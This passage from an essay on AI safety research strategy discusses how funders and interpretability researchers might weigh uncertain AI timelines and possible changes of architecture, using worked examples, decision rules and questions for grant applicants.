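More time would also bring more competition for good projects. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. A bigger field can do more in total, but each additional grant would probably achieve less.

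They also remark that superintelligence is especially likely to come from the current paradigm if timelines are short. They consider this relevant to safety because today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to respect human values than a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games. If that is right, superintelligence that arrived early would be somewhat less dangerous than it otherwise seems, and transformer research would have less leverage in the scenarios where its findings apply best. The remark supports Premise 1 only loosely, though, since the current paradigm is broader than the transformer.

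### Ord's broad timelines and the case for leaning short

Two months later, *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many experts give wide ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

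He argues that the longer transformative AI takes, the less the world will look like today's, so people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about work tailored to present conditions. He expects major changes in the core technologies of AI by 2035, and notes that transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote.

Ord also thinks AI safety researchers undervalue projects that take five years or more. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he acknowledged that such a project might lose as much as half its value. It would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

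Ord's discount covers only the risk of finishing too late. The findings of a five-year project on transformers also have to apply to whatever architecture is in use afterwards. If transformative AI arrives after the project ends, around Ord's median of about 12 years from now, persistence is 55% in the worked model. With a transfer of 0.3, the findings keep 68% of their usefulness. Multiplying this by Ord's 80% leaves about 55%, so a possible change of architecture reduces the project's expected usefulness more than the risk of being late does.

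One AI safety researcher agreed that timelines should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on short ones. Fewer people will have time to help if transformative AI comes soon, and it is easier to design useful work for a world that hasn't changed much. Short timelines are also riskier, and the researcher thought that most safety work does more good when the risk is higher. They gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

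On those figures, a five-year project would lose half its value, instead of the fifth it would lose on Ord's. That is a large difference, but a project three times as good as the next one would still be the better choice. The two forecasts are also of different events, since Ord's transformative AI could come later than full automation.

The claim that riskier situations offer more leverage is true only up to a point. Suppose a piece of research raises the odds of avoiding catastrophe by half. The gain in probability depends on where those odds start:

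| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the research | With the research | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |

People who agree on how likely each timeline is can still disagree about which to prepare for, because they differ on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe most of the remaining danger lies in unusually short timelines and focus there. Someone who expects catastrophe almost regardless of timing may focus on long timelines, because only those give safety work a realistic chance of succeeding.

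### Whether short-timeline work ages better

The researcher who replied to Ord also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thought that work aimed at long timelines tended to be less useful if they turn out to be short. If this holds for interpretability, it is a strong reason to prepare for short timelines, because less of the work would be wasted if that guess is wrong.

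Researchers' skills and some findings can remain useful when architectures change. Work on induction, for example, later helped researchers study Mamba. A feature dictionary that describes only one model does not carry over in this way. One comparison of short-timeline and long-timeline work mostly favoured short-timeline work, but it listed research that assumes the current deep learning paradigm as a possible exception, because new ideas could make that research irrelevant.

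Research aimed at long timelines can fail to transfer to short ones for a different reason. A correct general theory of neural representations would apply to transformers too, so it would still be relevant if advanced AI arrived early, but it might not be finished by then. A method that already works on several architectures is useful on either timeline. For interpretability, then, the claimed asymmetry between short-timeline and long-timeline research is mostly a difference in lead time, which a funder can't infer from how general a project is.

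Barez and colleagues give some support for keeping the two apart. They divide mechanistic interpretability into six research orientations and judge how soon each will have an impact:

| Orientation | Aim | Expected time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Practical safety measures without complete understanding | Short |
| Automated | Discovery at scale by AI pipelines | Short |
| Interpretability across time | Predicting and shaping behaviour through training | Medium |
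| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium |
| Developmental | How representations and abilities form during training | Long |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that fast work is often less tied to the transformer than slow work. Pragmatic researchers mainly use probes, steering vectors and behavioural tests, and researchers have already tried probes and steering vectors on recurrent models. Ambitious research aims at general understanding, but Barez and colleagues note that the representative work in all six orientations is almost exclusively about transformers. A ten-year effort to reverse-engineer one transformer would finish too late if timelines are short and might describe an obsolete design if they are long.

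Barez and colleagues rate ambitious work's robustness to deception by the model as high, compared with medium for pragmatic work and low for automated work. A funder who drops ambitious work because it is slow may therefore lose the approach best suited to a model that tries to hide what it is doing.

Another reason to favor projects suited to short timelines is that work for a long timeline can wait. If transformative AI doesn't come soon, everyone will be free to prepare for a later date. In a simplified example, 500 safety researchers face equal chances of its arrival in 10 and 20 years. If it doesn't arrive at year 10, they will all spend the next ten years preparing for the later date. To give both dates the same total effort, all 500 would therefore have to spend the first ten years preparing for the earlier one.

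This argument treats a year of work in the second decade as a perfect substitute for a year in the first. That is reasonable for building a feature dictionary, which researchers can only do once the model exists. But it is wrong for a theory that needs fifteen years of successive discoveries, because doubling the staff in year 11 can't replace the missing time. Taylor and MacAskill likewise warn that people can't postpone all long-timeline work without losing something. The argument therefore works better for projects that more people or better AI could speed up later than for those that have to proceed in sequence.

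### Three projects and three decision rules

A funder might be choosing between a feature dictionary for one current model, a method tested on both transformers and state space models, and a theory of how any trained network represents information. The values below are made up and leave out leverage for now. Early, middle and late mean arrival in about 3, 10 and 20 years.

| Project | Early | Middle | Late |
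|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tested method | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| General theory | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The dictionary is very useful if the first transformative system is a further-trained version of the model it describes. The theory is not useful until it is complete, but it would then apply to almost any system.

#### Maximising expected value

The most direct rule is to choose the project with the highest expected value. The result depends on the probabilities:

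| Probability of early / middle / late arrival | Feature dictionary | Tested method | General theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Leverage can change the choice even if the probabilities stay the same. Taylor's estimates imply that a future without a takeover is about 1.3 times as valuable in 2035 as in 2027, and about 0.75 times as valuable in 2045. Applying those ratios to the three dates in the middle row gives 4.1 for the dictionary, 5.2 for the method and 4.4 for the theory. Suppose a researcher with access to a leading company's models could reduce risk twice as much if arrival were early. The dictionary then rises to 7.7 and the method to 7.2. This researcher should build the dictionary, while a funder without that advantage should pay for the method, even though they agree about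 the dates.

The rule fails when people treat rough inputs as precise. In the middle row, the method beats the theory by 0.4, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the values. The calculation can also hide its most important assumption. The dictionary's early value of 9 assumes that developers keep training the same model. Suppose there is an even chance that they start again from random weights, which would leave the dictionary worth only 1. Its early value then falls to 5, the method is at least as good on every date, and no timeline, however short, could justify choosing the dictionary. A funder should then spend less time on timelines and more on finding out how the developer plans to train its next model.

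#### Requiring a good result on every timeline

A cautious funder might require every project to be worth at least 3 no matter when transformative AI arrives. Only the method meets this standard. The rule doesn't require any probabilities, and it keeps the funder from relying on a single confident forecast.

Ignoring probabilities is also the rule's weakness. Suppose early arrival has a 5% chance, middle arrival 35% and late arrival 60%. The theory's expected value is then 9.0 and the method's is 4.4, but the rule still rejects the theory because it is worth nothing if AI arrives early, the least likely case. The result also depends on which timelines the funder includes. If they include arrival in three months, a funder who follows the rule strictly will fund almost nothing.

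People may favour this kind of rule because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord listed choosing a plan to minimise regret as a common mistake about timelines. A project can turn out badly and still have been the best choice on the evidence available at the time.

#### Spreading a portfolio

The funder could also support all three projects. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this for someone who wants to do the most good in expectation, though people often cite it as the reason. If six grants for the method were each worth 4.8, they would total 28.8, while two grants for each project would total 26.4.

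The better reason is that each additional grant for the same kind of work usually adds less than the one before. Suppose it adds half as much. Six grants for the method are then worth 9.5 in total, while two for each project are worth 19.8. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best division becomes three grants for dictionaries, two for the method and one for theory. A change in the forecast now changes the shares instead of moving every grant to a different project, so small errors in the forecast affect the plan much less.

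A funder can go wrong by paying for weak projects just to have something for every timeline. If nobody competent has proposed a general theory, the money set aside for theory should go elsewhere or wait. Funders should also account for what others support, because the aim is balance across the whole field. If companies already pay for most feature dictionaries, one more may be worth little, and a foundation might do best to support none.

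### Why a researcher can specialise

Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't think each person has to hedge. He worries that people will treat one timeframe as certain and all make the same bet.

A funder has more reason than an individual researcher to spread its effort across projects, largely because of diminishing returns. One researcher's year is a small part of a field's effort, so it hardly lowers the value of the next year spent on the same problem. A foundation that pays for fifty years of work on that problem can exhaust the best opportunities. Researchers also lose more by dividing their time. Someone who spends four months each on dictionaries, experiments with Mamba and theory may not learn enough about any of them to contribute, whereas a foundation can hire a specialist in each.

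The choice of project also depends on what a person is able to do. An employee of a frontier company may have access to weights and training checkpoints that no outsider can see, which makes model-specific work a natural choice. A mathematician without that access may contribute more to theory, even if both expect AGI in 2028. Students have a reason to consider longer timelines, because they will have more skill and influence in ten years than in two.

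Organisations don't always need to diversify. A small foundation with one expert grant-maker can, much like an individual, concentrate on what that person judges well, provided larger funders cover the rest. An individual who advises many students should avoid steering them all toward projects that assume the same AI timeline.

### What funders and research teams ask for

Recent funding calls mostly list problems and methods as their priorities. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered between $300,000 and $1 million for interpretability projects lasting one to three years. It listed three directions: detecting deceptive behaviour in language models, steering models to be more truthful, and applying either kind of method. None specifies an architecture or an AI timeline.

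Schmidt Sciences also wants tools that generalise to realistic uses and outperform baselines. A probe that works only on transformers could meet both requirements, because a tool can generalise from a benchmark to real conversations without generalising to a new kind of network. The foundation describes the programme as a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment if it finds signs of meaningful progress. Paying in stages lets a funder respond to news about timelines and architectures before committing most of the money.

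When funders set the length of a grant, they are betting on timelines. In a separate programme on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million for one to three years and planned to announce its decisions in summer 2026. Projects that started that autumn would finish between late 2027 and late 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, so on their forecast a three-year project would have to produce useful results well before its final report.

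Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spread its money more widely in 2025, planning to spend roughly $40 million in five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Its guide for applicants covered adversarial testing, model transparency and theoretical approaches to alignment, among other topics. Work on these topics will pay off at different times, so the foundation diversified across timelines to some extent, whether or not it meant to. But a funder that sorts applications only by topic can't easily tell how much money it has committed to each timeline, because one transparency project could have a lead time of six months and another ten years.

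Research teams face the same choice on a smaller scale. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda wrote that his team at Google DeepMind chooses only important problems that suit interpretability researchers and that they can study on today's models. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether they can find an objective task that validates what they have learned.

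Nanda discussed neither architecture nor how soon AGI will arrive, but his filters affect which architectures researchers study and how long they can wait for results. Studying today's models means studying mostly transformers, and a two-week check makes it hard to justify a theory that produces nothing measurable for years. That policy is sensible for one team in a varied field, but if every team adopted it, the field would have very little ready for an AGI that arrived late and used an unfamiliar architecture.

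### Questions for applicants

A grant-maker doesn't need a precise forecast to find out how much a project depends on one. The following questions would bring out most of the differences between the three projects above:

- **When could someone outside the project first use a result?** A three-year grant may produce a working monitor after six months or nothing until the end. The date of the first usable result matters more than the date of the final paper.
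- **Which parts of the network does the method need?** A method that reads the residual stream has a better chance of surviving than one that displays attention weights. Applicants could explain what they would have to change to run it on a hybrid such as Kimi K3.
- **What happens when the developer trains a new model from scratch?** An answer should include the cost of repeating the work, in computing time and human labels.
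- **How does a new architecture compare with a retrained transformer?** Without that comparison, applicants may blame the architecture for losses that any new model would cause.
- **What would be useful if the project stopped halfway?** A tested dataset or a clear account of failed approaches could help whoever takes over, including an AI system. Half a proof may not.
- **Why do the work now?** An applicant whose project is mostly programming should explain why agents couldn't do it later for less.
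- **Who would use the result, and do they have access to the model?** A probe can't protect anyone if the company that runs the model won't install it.

Barez and colleagues recommend estimating how much mechanistic interpretability as a whole would improve safety, compared with other uses of the same resources, before investing heavily in it.

### Observations that should change the weights

Funders should decide in advance which news would change their portfolios, because they can easily treat any striking announcement as support for a view they already hold. The table lists some observations that would be relevant to the three projects.

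| Observation | Likely change |
|---|---|
| A leading company reveals that its best model rarely looks up stored tokens | Less for tools that study attention heads, and more for methods tested on several architectures |
| Developers build several flagships in a row by further training the same weights | More for feature dictionaries and other results about those models |
| Findings carry over to large hybrids about as well as to retrained transformers | More confidence that transformer research will be useful after a change of architecture |
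| AI agents reliably find features that control a model's behaviour | Less for dictionary-building that agents could do later, and more for checking their results |
| Governments halt large training runs for years while research on new designs continues | More for theory and general methods |
| Most other funders move to short-timeline projects | More for good long-timeline projects, which would have become neglected |

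A measured speed-up in AI research is a reason to favour projects with quick results. It is a weaker reason to choose transformer-specific projects, because faster research could also bring new architectures sooner. The most promising quick project might be a probe that someone has already tested on a hybrid model.

A funder's probabilities also change as time passes. If three years go by without transformative AI, the funder who began with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% can rule out the early scenario and raise the other two to 67% and 33%. The general theory then looks much better than the method, at 7.3 compared with 4.7, but only if the funder has supported it from the start. A funder who waited would have seven years left before the middle date instead of ten, and the theory might not be ready in time.

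It also matters why a forecast changed. If forecasters bring their dates forward because a company announced a new kind of network that learns from far less data, a funder should raise the probability of early arrival but cut the dictionary's early value, perhaps to almost nothing.
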